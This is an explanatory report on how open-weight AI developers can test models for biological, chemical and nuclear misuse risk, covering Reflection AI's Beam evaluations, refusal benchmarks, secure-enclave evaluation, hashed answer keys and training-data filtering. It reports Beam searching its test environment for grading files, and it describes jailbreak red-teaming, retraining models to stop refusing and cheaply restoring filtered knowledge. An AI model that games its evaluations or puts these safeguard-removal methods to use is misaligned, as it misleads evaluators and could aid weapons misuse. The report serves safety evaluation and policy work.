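If the group did get the list, a classifier would be useful only for a service that the group runs itself. There, the group could monitor conversations as Anthropic does, provided it had a second tool or spare staff to deal with false alarms. The group could also publish the classifier with the model's weights, but nobody who ran the model elsewhere would have to use it. Publishing it might also reveal what the NNSA considers suspicious, since anyone could test which prompts it flagged.

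The list could still be useful before release, for example to find and remove training documents that contain the same warning signs. Nobody appears to have published a trial of this, so the case for it is an inference from how the classifier works. False alarms matter much less here, because wrongly deleting 1% of the harmless nuclear documents would hardly affect the model, and nobody would have to review them. Missed documents matter more, because the same fact often appears in several places. If a filter caught 94.8% of documents and its misses were independent, a fact that appeared in ten documents would have about a 41% chance of surviving in at least one. A filter for textbooks and papers would also need its own test, since Anthropic and the NNSA checked theirs on short prompts.

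The group could also run a coarse test of the finished model. This would involve training a private copy to stop refusing, asking it questions based on the indicators, and recording how often it gives specific technical answers rather than vague or evasive ones. Without the secret answer key, the group couldn't tell good answers from confident nonsense. But if the model gave few specific answers even after a serious attempt to get them, that would be modest evidence that it isn't much help. If it answered most of the questions in detail, the group would have a reason to delay the release and ask the government to look at the model.

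## How one open-weight company tested with hired expertise

Two former Google DeepMind researchers founded Reflection AI in 2024, and the company trained its first model, Beam, on more than 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips. According to Mynavi News' *米Reflection、オープンウェイトAI「Beam」発表 中国製モデルに推論効率で挑む* (2026), it has raised about $4.7 billion and signed computing contracts worth more than $7 billion. Its safety testing therefore shows the most a newcomer can buy, not what a university group could manage. Even with these resources, the company relied on outsiders for much of the biological expertise behind its tests.

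Deutscher (2026) reports in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* that Reflection AI published Beam's weights on 16 October 2026. The company also published code for training the model further and tools for measuring how that training affects its safeguards.

### What Reflection hired and borrowed

SecureBio supplied the biology question sets, two computer-based tasks on DNA design, and the BioTIER refusal test. Reflection worked with an outside firm, Nemesys Insights, to design the marking scheme for a trial with human participants. Two outside specialists in influenza research helped write the scheme, and another provider recruited the participants.

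Reflection also paid people to attack the model. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes 1,500 hours of red-teaming, or about nine months of full-time work for one person, with two data suppliers, Handshake and Mercor. The testers covered 13 kinds of harm, so an even split would have given each kind about 115 hours.

Another firm, Gray Swan, used an automated attacker that made up to 200 attempts at each of 50 biological and 50 chemical scenarios. Individual attempts rarely succeeded, and the attacker got harmful help in fewer than half of the scenarios. That would be a fairly good result for a monitored chatbot, because the company running it could close the user's account long before the 200th attempt. It is less reassuring for an open-weight model, since someone running a private copy can keep trying.

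Reflection ran the question sets itself, on Beam and 12 other open-weight models, and decided what the results meant for the release.

### How Beam scored in biology

Beam beat the human reference on all four sets of written questions:

| Test | Beam | Human reference | Beam's rank among 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 48.5% | 33% | 8th |
| Virology, text-only questions | 52% | 21.1% | joint 3rd |
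| Human pathogens | 61% | 31% | 1st |
| World-Class Biology | 37.9% | 14% | 8th |

The virology reference is the experts' score. SecureBio says the other three references are higher than a typical expert's score. For molecular biology and human pathogens, each expert answered only questions in their own field, while Beam answered all the questions. That favours the humans, although exact-match scoring also makes the gaps look larger than they are.

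Beam's first place on human pathogens means little, because all 13 models outscored the experts on that topic and the top five scored too close together to rank.

The two DNA tasks had ten sequences each. In one, the model planned how to order and assemble a piece of DNA, which is routine work in many laboratories. The other tested whether the model could get a hazardous sequence past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Nobody ordered any DNA, so the results show only how the designs performed against software and graders.

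Beam came eleventh on both tasks. It passed 23 of the 28 assembly attempts that it completed, while three other models passed all of theirs. On the screening task it averaged 27.9%, against 46.2% for the leader, Kimi K3. When only the best of its three attempts at each sequence was counted, it scored 51.6% and ranked fifth. The best attempt is probably more relevant than the average for judging misuse, since someone with a private copy can try as often as they like. They would still need a way to tell which attempt was best.

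During both tasks, Beam searched its test environment for files about how it would be graded. It found nothing useful, so the scores are probably sound. But a model that finds such files could look more capable than it is, and a small developer would notice only if somebody read the logs.

### What the refusal scores measure

Beam never refused the DNA-screening task, although it refuses many direct questions about dangerous biology. On BioTIER, it refused 64.6% of the 398 high-risk prompts. Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77.1%, gpt-oss-120b refused 61.3%, and the other ten models each refused at most 35.9%. Beam also answered 97.2% of the harmless prompts, so it wasn't refusing every prompt that mentioned a virus.

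The result is good only by the standards of open-weight models. Beam answered more than a third of the 249 prompts about catastrophic harm. BioTIER doesn't measure whether answers are correct, so some of them may have been useless.

Marshall and colleagues ran the same prompts on 52 models and found refusal rates from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Beam's 64.6% is hard to compare with those rates because gpt-oss-120b scored 47.1% in their run and 61.3% in Reflection's. The two groups used different models as graders, and their settings may also have differed. Since the same model's scores on the same prompts differed by 14 points, published scores are a poor substitute for rerunning the comparison models, as Reflection did.

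Reflection also built its own refusal tests and used a model to grade the responses. On 600 responses, the model agreed with the majority of three human annotators 91.5% of the time. A small developer could make the same comparison without hiring a virologist.

After release, companies that keep their weights private can still change how often a model refuses. When Marshall and colleagues retested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in July 2026, its refusal rate had risen from 45.5% to 73.5% within weeks, apparently because Google had added safeguards. Reflection can publish a more cautious version of Beam, but it can't update the copies people already have.

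People who download Beam can also train it to stop refusing. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested a version trained this way, as Wallace and colleagues describe, but Reflection reports no such test of Beam. Reflection may already have had a suitable version, because it made Beam by combining one version trained mainly for coding and reasoning with another trained for safety. The first had not been through the dedicated safety training, so running the biology tests on it might have shown what Beam can answer when it doesn't tend to refuse.

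Refusals might have made little difference on the written questions. Beam refused 4.9% of the World-Class Biology questions, and leaving those out raises its score from 37.9% to 39.8%. Refusals could matter much more when a person spends hours asking for help with a weapon.

### The planning trial

Reflection tested that situation with 20 people who had no scientific training and at most an undergraduate education. Ten used a pre-release version of Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Aliases hid which model each person was using.

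Participants had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus in a laboratory, using only their assigned model. Scientists had already reconstructed this virus and published the work, so the task didn't require new research. Participants did no laboratory work, unlike the novices in the laboratory trials.

The marking scheme had 14 pass-or-fail indicators, weighted by importance, that made up 80% of the final score. The other 20% depended on how far a plan progressed correctly through the required stages. The experts left out several key indicators because a complete list of what a working plan needs would be hazardous.

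This was a sensible precaution, but it limits what the scores mean. The scheme can help compare two plans, but a plan could score well on the 14 indicators and still fail because of something the scheme didn't cover. Reflection also describes a single expert applying the scheme, whereas Gupta and colleagues had experts grade each plan in their study four to six times.

The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi group averaged 6.6. Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi. One person in the Kimi group scored 56, and without that person the group's average would have been about 1.1.

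Reflection sees slight evidence here that Beam is safer than Kimi K3, but acknowledges that the difference isn't statistically significant. The evidence is close to nil, because only three of the 20 people scored above zero, and two of them used Kimi. If the models were equally helpful, the Kimi group would still have at least two of the three non-zero scores half the time.

### Whether the trial rules out uplift

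The company's main conclusion was that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". But the trial had no group working without a model, so it couldn't measure uplift. A group with a search engine would have shown how far novices get without Beam or Kimi.

The missing group would matter less if almost everyone with a model scored zero. Nobody can score below zero, so a person who scores zero with Beam can't have gained anything on this scale. If 99% of novices scored zero with Beam, it could be helping at most 1% of them, however well novices do with a search engine.

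Ten people are far too few to establish that. Suppose that a fraction *p* of all such novices would get a non-zero score with Beam. The chance that at most one person in ten does so is

(1 − *p*)¹⁰ + 10*p*(1 − *p*)⁹

One non-zero score in ten gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of about 0.25% to 44.5%. Kimi had two in ten, which gives an interval of about 3% to 56%.

Reflection would have needed about 300 participants, all scoring zero, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of novices would score anything. The trial does support the weaker claim that most novices like these would score zero in five hours.

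The person who scored 56 deserves more attention than the averages. Reflection rightly treats this score as an outlier, but one success could be enough for a disaster. Someone with no scientific training used a free model for five hours and got much further than the other 19 participants. Perhaps they knew more biology than the recruiters realised or were unusually good at questioning a chatbot, or the expert may have marked the plan generously. Asking a second expert to regrade the plan and giving the same person a different task would cost little and could help separate these explanations.

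Beam's nine zeros are also hard to interpret, because Beam refuses high-risk prompts much more often than Kimi K3 does. Some participants may have failed because of refusals rather than gaps in the model's knowledge. If so, a version of Beam trained not to refuse could have produced a different result.

Reflection acknowledges that the trial was small and covered only one pathogen, and treats it as one piece of evidence among several. The company is also in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

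### Why comparison makes the decision easier

Reflection rated Beam's marginal biological risk as "Limited" under a policy called the Open Safety Framework. This rating means a model doesn't materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders or expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models.

Measuring Beam's absolute danger would require estimates of how many people would try to misuse it, how far it would take them and how often they would succeed. Nobody has good estimates of these. A comparison avoids most of the problem, because attackers can already download Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 and would presumably use whichever model helped them most. If *b* is the help they can get from the best existing model and *m* is the help they can get from the new one, the release adds

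max(*b*, *m*) − *b*

which is zero whenever *m* is no greater than *b*. The developer doesn't need to know how dangerous either model is. It only has to show that its own model isn't more helpful than the best one already available, for any task that matters to an attacker.

Comparing models also removes some of the error in the tests, because a question set that exaggerates how useful one model would be in a laboratory probably does so for every model. A developer that can't interpret its own model's score of 52% can still see that a rival's model scored higher, at 56.4%.

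Reflection has a reasonable case by this standard. Beam ranked between first and eleventh, and it came first only once, by a meaningless margin. The comparison with 12 models supports the rating much better than the planning trial does.

BioTIER provides some further support. DeepSeek-V3.1, the most permissive model that Marshall and colleagues tested, answered 379 of the 398 high-risk prompts at least some of the time. Adding five more models raised the total only to 388. Another permissive model would therefore answer few questions that existing models refuse, though it could give attackers better answers, which a count of refusals would not measure.

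The formula also leaves out cost and convenience. Reflection says that Beam matches GLM-5.2 on advanced reasoning with three to four times less computation. Help Net Security's *Reflection’s Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026) calls this a rough estimate that omits several costs of running a model. The saving would be trivial for someone who wants a single plan, but it could matter more to someone running many copies of a model for weeks. The published code for further training might also make Beam easier to alter than a rival with the same scores.

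Choosing the baseline also takes judgement. Zhang points out that marginal-risk comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish. Reflection handled part of this well by running all 13 models under similar conditions. But it compared them as published, and an attacker could improve any of them. If extra training improves Beam more than it improves the other models, the comparison would not show it.

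### The rising baseline

The main objection to comparing new models with released ones, raised by Tse and colleagues, is that small increases add up over successive releases. Measurement error makes this more likely. On a 100-question test, a developer can't reliably tell a model that is three points better than its rivals from one that is equally good, so it could honestly call the difference immaterial. After five such releases, the best score would be 15 points higher, even though no developer had knowingly published a more dangerous model.

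Beam's results are now part of the baseline, so the next developer can compare its own model with Beam's 61% on human pathogens, the highest score of the 13.

A developer could reply that holding its model back wouldn't lower the baseline. People already have Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 on their own machines, so withholding an equally capable model would deprive legitimate users without taking anything away from attackers. The argument seems right for a model that is no better than the existing ones. It doesn't work for a model that is slightly more dangerous, and developers often can't tell which kind they have.

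*Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes a stricter position, arguing that decisions about releasing weights should depend on demonstrated safety and the risk in context, not on precedent. By that standard, the existence of Kimi K3 wouldn't be enough to justify releasing Beam. But Krueger told the Canadian parliament that existing tests can't show that a model is safe. If that is true, requiring demonstrated safety could block almost any capable open-weight model.

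Developers could also compare each new model with a fixed set of old ones, as well as with the latest. That would show how far the whole field had moved since a given date, even if each step was too small to notice. The comparison would be easy, because old open-weight models remain available and anyone can rerun them on a new test. Deciding what to do when the total increase becomes too large is harder, since one developer that stops can't prevent the others from continuing.

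### Thin evidence on chemistry, and none on nuclear knowledge

Reflection also rated Beam's chemical risk as Limited, but on much less evidence. The only test of chemical knowledge was the public WMDP-Chem set, on which Beam scored well below its best rival. There was no chemical equivalent of the influenza trial, in which people tried to produce a plan and a specialist marked it.

The company concludes that Beam's chemical knowledge "remains at the level of general, publicly available science". WMDP-Chem can't establish this, because its writers removed the sensitive questions. Beam's score is better evidence for the narrower claim that it knows no more chemistry than its rivals, as long as the models compare the same way on sensitive knowledge as on the rest.

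Gray Swan's automated attacks also covered chemistry. In Reflection's own refusal tests, Beam refused or redirected 86.2% of harmful requests about chemical weapons. Both tests measured whether the model would answer harmful requests, and a person with the weights can change that.

Reflection rates four risks: biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which means a model acting in ways its operators can't stop or correct. It doesn't rate nuclear weapons, but its refusal tests and hired red-teaming covered nuclear and radiological weapons. Beam refused or redirected 87.8% of harmful requests in the refusal tests. Reflection gives no separate nuclear results for the red-teaming.

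A private company doesn't need classified information to check whether a model refuses questions about nuclear weapons. Judging whether the model's answers are correct is harder, and more money wouldn't have got Reflection past the secrecy rules. But Reflection could have tested Beam's basic knowledge with public questions on reactor physics and nuclear engineering, as OpenAI did for o1.

### Relying on tests of an earlier model

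Small groups often take someone else's open-weight model and train it further for a particular purpose. They may be able to rely on tests of the original. OpenAI used this reasoning in *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*. It had trained gpt-oss further to classify content according to a written policy, without adding any biological or cybersecurity data. It therefore decided that its earlier worst-case study of gpt-oss also applied to the new models, though it still tested how they behaved in ordinary chat.

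OpenAI is not a small developer, but a university group could make the same argument about its own version of gpt-oss without recruiting virologists. The group would need to know what was in its training data. If it added biology papers, or training that greatly improved the model's general reasoning, the earlier result might no longer apply.

The argument also depends on how good the original tests were. A group that builds on gpt-oss can cite OpenAI's worst-case study, which tested a version of the model that no longer refused. Beam's scores come from a model that still refused, so a group whose training weakened those refusals, even by accident, would need to run the biology tests again.

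## Testing without seeing the secret, and removing dangerous knowledge instead

A group that has to rerun the biology tests needs the questions, but the people who hold the most informative ones have good reason not to share them. A copy could reach someone planning an attack, or end up in a model's training data and spoil the test. Researchers have proposed several ways to test a model without showing the developer the questions. These methods differ mainly in who has to trust whom.

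### Vetted sharing

The simplest method is for the holder to check who is asking before sending the files. The WMDP team does a light version of this with the 24,453 biology documents that accompany its question set. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Ignorance* that researchers must register and apply for access. SecureBio also plans to offer its BioTIER prompts to developers for testing before release.

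The developer gets everything this way, including the model's wrong answers, so it can learn from the result. The holder has to trust the developer's intentions, its security and its ability to keep the questions out of future training data, which even honest developers often fail to do. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models.

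The risk also grows with each recipient. If each of 30 developers had a 2% chance of leaking the files in a given year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. So whoever holds the files will probably prefer a few large recipients to many small ones. A volunteer project with pseudonymous members and no legal entity to sign an agreement would be among the last choices.

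### Hashed answer keys

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes publishing the questions but only hashes of the answers. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string. Websites store passwords in this form.

Several experts write questions and send them to an organiser with hashed answers. They hash each answer together with its question so that nobody can prepare one list of hashed answers and reuse it for every question. The organiser then sends the questions to the other experts, who return hashes of their own answers. The organiser keeps a question if enough experts reply and their hashes match. This lets the organiser check whether the experts agree without seeing their answers.

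Suppose that one question is "Which metal has the highest melting point?" and the experts' answer is "tungsten". With invented hashes, a developer might see this:

| Answer hashed with the question | Hash | Matches the published key? |
|---|---|---|
| tungsten | 8c41f0 | Yes |
| rhenium | 27d9b3 | No |
| tungsten metal | e05a6c | No |

If the hashed answer is "tungsten", a developer whose model answers "rhenium" learns only that the answer is wrong. "Tungsten metal" is also rejected, even though it is right, because a small change in the text produces a completely different hash. Each answer therefore needs exactly one standard form, such as the official name of a chemical. An explanation of why a cell culture died has no standard form, so this method can't handle most questions about tacit knowledge.

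Guessing is a bigger problem. There are 118 known elements, so anyone can hash all their names with the question and see which one matches. Bricman's defence is a deliberately slow hash function, with settings that allow about one hash a minute on one core of an ordinary processor. That makes little difference when there are few possible answers:

| Kind of answer | Possible answers | Time to try them all on one core |
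|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 2 minutes |
| Four-option multiple choice | 4 | 4 minutes |
| A chemical element | 118 | about 2 hours |
| Any selection from ten statements | 1,024 | about 17 hours |
| A name from a list of 100,000 chemicals | 100,000 | about 69 days |
| Ten random letters | 141 trillion | about 270 million years |

With 100 cores, the 69 days would fall to about 17 hours. Hashing would therefore do almost nothing to protect the answers to WMDP's multiple-choice questions, and little to protect those in the Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions have at most ten statements.

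Real answers aren't random letters, and a language model can suggest the most likely ones. Bricman points out that a model that usually gets a question wrong may still produce the right answer somewhere in 100 attempts. An attacker could check all 100 against the published hash in less than two hours and learn which one is correct. This probably rules out publishing hashes of secret answers about nuclear weapons, because a hash would confirm a correct guess to anyone who made one, and US rules forbid cleared staff from giving that kind of confirmation.

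The questions are also public, and might draw attention to the topics that worry experts. Bricman suggests hiding the important questions among less sensitive ones, but this makes the score harder to interpret. If only a tenth of the questions matter, a model could score 90% while getting all the important ones wrong. Nothing stops a developer from lying about its score. Hashed keys are best suited to an honest developer testing its own model on questions with obscure one-word answers.

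### Sealed computing

When a company wants to keep its weights secret and an evaluator wants to keep its questions secret, one of them normally has to give up that secrecy. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements protect evaluators especially poorly. For example, if the evaluator sends its questions through the company's ordinary service, the company can read them.

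A secure enclave offers a way round this. It is a computing environment whose processor encrypts everything in memory, so that even the company operating the machine can't read it. A test runs roughly as follows:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into it and publishes certificates that let outsiders recognise its signature.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip signs a hash of the software it is running.
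3. The developer and the evaluator each check the signature, and compare the hash with that of the software they agreed to use.
4. The developer sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the questions, both through encrypted connections.
5. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results to whoever is supposed to get them, and shuts down.

Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer and believe that it won't collude with the cloud company. They also have to trust the software, since a program inside the enclave could copy the questions out. They could check for this by inspecting the code, but the code may contain trade secrets too. Trask and colleagues therefore let each side black out parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts use only approved functions that can't send data out.

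OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for this purpose, ran a first pilot in 2024 with UK AISI and Anthropic. Instead of real secrets, the partners used the old open model GPT-2 and five rows from a public biology dataset. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the exercise took 28 minutes. The machines ran for just over one minute, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

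In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first such tests with real secrets on both sides, run on its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, ran unused prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark owned by the MLCommons consortium. Singapore's AI safety institute ran its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither evaluator could see the model's weights and that Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

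The protection was weaker than the design called for. Google's engineers found it too hard to rebuild the model's software from open parts, so nobody outside Google could inspect all of it, which AVERI knew and accepted. The partners also relied on Google's services to verify the chip's signed report. The method is meant to work without the evaluator having to trust the other side, but Google owned the model, ran the cloud and helped verify the enclave. This was probably acceptable for a pilot, but an evaluator with a dangerous answer key should want stronger protection.

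Nobody appears to have announced an enclave test with classified questions. The AILuminate test could count as a hazardous test run in an enclave, since some of its prompts covered CBRN weapons and explosives. Others covered hate speech, self-harm and cyberattacks. The prompts check whether a model gives a harmful response, and AVERI's own staff judged the responses. This is quite different from checking a model's weapons knowledge against an expert's answer key. Trask and colleagues publish no scores.

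The US government is interested in the method. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, signed an agreement with OpenMined in March 2026. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) gives national security as one reason a test might have to stay confidential. However, the agreement covers research into methods, and the announcement doesn't mention a weapons test. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, expect the technique to matter for highly sensitive tests by governments. Before the technique could be used with secret material, officials would have to accept a commercial enclave as a lawful place to hold it, which encryption alone doesn't guarantee.

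### When the weights will be public anyway

An open-weight developer doesn't need most of this setup. Enclaves are complicated because they have to protect both the developer's weights and the evaluator's questions, and this developer will soon publish its weights. Trask and colleagues call the problem "trivial" for open-weight models, because evaluators can download the weights and run their questions on their own computers.

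The developer can send the evaluator a copy of the model before release. The evaluator can then retrain the copy to stop refusing, ask it any question, and return only a verdict. If the copy leaks, people get the model a few weeks early, which is a small loss. But if the verdict is bad and the developer decides not to publish, the evaluator has to guard a dangerous model.

The evaluator needs to know that the developer will publish the same model it sent. This is easy to check with a hash. The evaluator publishes a hash of the files it tested, and anyone who downloads the model can compare. (Nobody can guess a file of many gigabytes, so the weakness of hashed answers doesn't arise.)

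This is one of the few areas where a small open-weight developer has an advantage over a large closed one. It has almost nothing to protect, so a short agreement might replace months of work by lawyers and engineers. But it still has to find an evaluator willing to run the test.

### What a bare score leaves out

If the evaluator returns only the word "fail", its questions are safe, but the developer doesn't know whether the model failed on viruses or toxins, or whether it failed badly or by a single question. The developer can do little beyond cancelling the release, removing all biology from the training data and retraining, or guessing what to fix. It also can't dispute a mistake, such as a grader marking a confident but nonsensical answer as correct.

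Bricman explains how returning only the number of correct answers can still leak the key. Suppose a test has 100 four-option questions, and a developer may submit a list of answers as often as it likes and receive the total. It submits one list, changes the answer to the first question and submits again. If the total rises, the new answer is right, and if it falls, the old one was. If it stays the same, the right answer is one of the other two options, and one more submission shows which. Repeating this for every question reveals the whole key in at most 201 submissions.

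An evaluator can prevent this by running the developer's model on its own systems and limiting the number of tests. The developer then can't choose the answers, and one or two total scores reveal very little about any single question.

Feedback by topic would be more useful. A developer that learns its model is strong on one family of techniques but unremarkable elsewhere can look for the training documents behind that strength. But if the feedback leaks, an attacker also learns which model to use for what. Full transcripts would help the developer most but are the most dangerous to share, because a graded transcript shows which answers are correct. The NNSA made a compromise of this sort when its officials wrote a list of warning signs that Anthropic could receive without the facts behind it.

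Detailed feedback can also make the next test less reliable. A developer that fixes only the weaknesses it hears about may pass the retest even though the rest of the model is unchanged. An evaluator should therefore reserve some questions for the retest. For biology, it seems reasonable to name the broad topic and withhold the questions. For classified nuclear questions, even naming the topic may reveal too much.

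### Filtering the training data

A developer that can't find out what its model knows could instead try to keep it from learning dangerous things. O'Brien and colleagues, mostly from the nonprofit EleutherAI and UK AISI, tested this on language models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each model from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), either including or excluding text related to biological threats.

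Their filter used a list of terms that another language model had extracted from the WMDP documents. It flagged any document containing at least two of the terms, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. The stronger version of the filter deleted every flagged document. A milder version did the same in the main phase, but in the final phase it passed flagged documents to a small classifier trained on expert-labelled examples. This reduced the share deleted in the final phase from 9.36% to 4.96%.

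Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips. At $4 per chip-hour, that costs about $11,500, a small part of the cost of training a model from scratch.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge, but scored close to chance on biothreat questions answered without seeing the options side by side. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on the WMDP documents. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards added after training had usually failed within several hundred steps. Further training on harmless Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the added safeguards. This resistance is valuable for open-weight models because most people who retrain them have ordinary purposes.

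The resistance is less impressive when measured in dollars. The 300 million tokens are about 1/1,800 of the original training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such retraining run would cost around $50 if the attacker already had suitable documents.

O'Brien and colleagues think that obtaining the documents may be the real obstacle. The WMDP materials were expensive to produce, and truly dangerous text should be harder to collect than a harmless proxy. This seems right, but then the filter is only as strong as the control over the documents. Researchers who register can get the collection that was used both to help build this filter and to undo it.

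The scores may exaggerate how much dangerous knowledge outside WMDP the filter removed, because the filter's terms came from WMDP documents and the test used WMDP questions. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original set, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that models could answer from the options alone. The models were also weak for their size even before filtering, so the study can't show what a much more capable model might work out from the science that remains.

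### Later work on filtering

Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein models, the specialised kind that a small biology group might release. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters without viral proteins. The filter reduced performance on viruses more in larger models and barely changed performance on other proteins. But retraining on the missing proteins restored the lost ability for less than $80, even in the largest model. Viral sequences are mostly public, so an attacker could easily find the data.

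Other researchers have tried to make the removal more precise. Deleting a whole document also deletes its harmless parts, so *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters parts of documents instead. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes training a model so that the unwanted knowledge collects in one set of parameters, which the developer then erases. In the paper's experiments, this method handled mislabelled documents better than filtering did.

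*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) goes further by pushing the model away from the unwanted subject throughout training. The experiments used medical text as a stand-in for dangerous material. In a model with a billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much text to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone. If the same ratio applied to the $50 attack, the price would rise to about $1,000. That price still wouldn't stop a serious attacker, but needing 20 times as much specialised text might.

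### Who decides what to remove

Filtering needs less expertise than testing in one respect, because a developer can delete a whole subject without knowing which statements about it are true, while grading an answer requires knowing whether it is correct. The stronger filter in *Deep Ignorance* worked much like this, and nobody had to read the documents it deleted.

The cost of such bluntness is lost science. A model without virology is of little use to people who develop vaccines, so somebody has to say where the dangerous part begins. BioTIER, SecureBio's refusal test, is also a guide to this. Marshall and colleagues divide biology into three tiers:

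- A very small set of topics with catastrophic potential, which developers should leave out of training data and which models should refuse to discuss with general users.
- Research with notable potential for misuse, which belongs in restricted models for verified scientists.
- Related biology that carries no direct risk, which every model should be free to learn and discuss.

Each tier breaks down into themes and narrower categories, so an engineer with no biology training can at least see which subjects the experts would remove. But the guide isn't a working filter. It comes with only a few hundred prompts, while O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier on almost 200,000 documents. A language model could probably label documents by tier, but a biologist should check a sample, especially of documents near the boundaries between tiers.

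An outside biologist might be able to do that without the developer handing over its data. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes a project with EleutherAI in which outsiders ran queries on a private training dataset without seeing it. A similar arrangement could let SecureBio, for example, search for documents that a filter missed.

### How the knowledge comes back

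Even a perfect filter removes only what the model would have remembered. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a paper's abstract and a question about it, the models answered well. A user can supply missing information in the same way by connecting a filtered model to a search engine. Another safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous subjects, prevented this, but none of the defences the researchers tried worked when they combined the supplied text with retraining.

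O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with a search engine could have found the same pages without the model, so the model may add little help. This is a fair point about facts that are easy to find and understand. It is weaker for a novice who can't tell which of 50 papers matters, because a model that reads all 50 could still help them. Filtering is probably most useful for knowledge that is hard to find online, including much tacit knowledge, because a search can't easily restore it.

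Most small developers can't use this safeguard directly because they start from a model that somebody else has already trained on the documents. Methods for removing that knowledge from the model fail after a few hundred steps of retraining. These developers can filter the data they add, and they can choose a base model whose maker filtered the original data, but to choose one they need to know what the maker removed. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies had mentioned filtering their training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked.

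## What governments supply, and the case for relying on them

A developer that can't find out what its base model learned could ask a government to test the finished model. In the United States, it would start with CAISI, which the administration had renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by October 2026. Most of the center's published work carries the older name.

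### Agreements with the largest developers

In May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic have renegotiated their agreements from 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI now has voluntary agreements with five large developers.

NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, reports in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none, so testers can see what information a model can provide as well as what it refuses. The agreements also allow tests in classified environments.

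CAISI borrows much of its expertise from other agencies through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members in November 2024 as the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy with ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They agreed to share experts and equipment, build tests together and run joint red-teaming on subjects including nuclear, chemical and biological security. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

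The taskforce nominally has everything that weapons testing requires: domain experts, laboratories, classified information and permission to use it. A ten-person group has no clear way to get access to these. It could write to CAISI, the industry's main point of contact for testing, but NIST doesn't promise a test to everyone who asks. NIST also doesn't break down the 40 evaluations, so outsiders can't tell how many covered weapons or used classified information.

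### What the 2024 memorandum ordered

In October 2024, President Biden set out a plan that would have suited open-weight developers well. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gave the Commerce Department voluntary, unclassified testing for biological, chemical and hacking risks. It gave nuclear risk to the Energy Department, acting mainly through the NNSA, which was to seek to develop within 120 days:

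- systems for running classified and unclassified tests, including tests that use Restricted Data
- automated tests, with regular updates
- an interface through which experts could question a model
- technical and legal arrangements for moving models into these facilities quickly, including open-weight models

The department was to complete its first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model. It was to test the model without significant changes and, where appropriate, after further training that might make it more capable. OpenAI did something similar with gpt-oss in biology, and it's the right approach for a model that anyone will be able to alter.

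The memorandum also called for classified tests of chemical and biological risks. Several agencies were to write a plan for these tests, and the Energy Department was to set up a pilot project with the staff and facilities to run them.

The 120 days ended in February 2025, and it's unclear how much of this exists. The Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) restates the NNSA's duties, but it was published the day after the memorandum, too early to report any results. The NNSA tested Claude, but it began that work before the memorandum.

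The NNSA has since approved its first cloud environment for secret and Restricted Data, developed with Amazon Web Services. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* links this environment to a government programme that uses AI for scientific research. The environment could perhaps also hold a model for testing, but the article doesn't mention such a plan. Officials may have built the testing facility without announcing it, in which case a small developer wouldn't know whom to ask.

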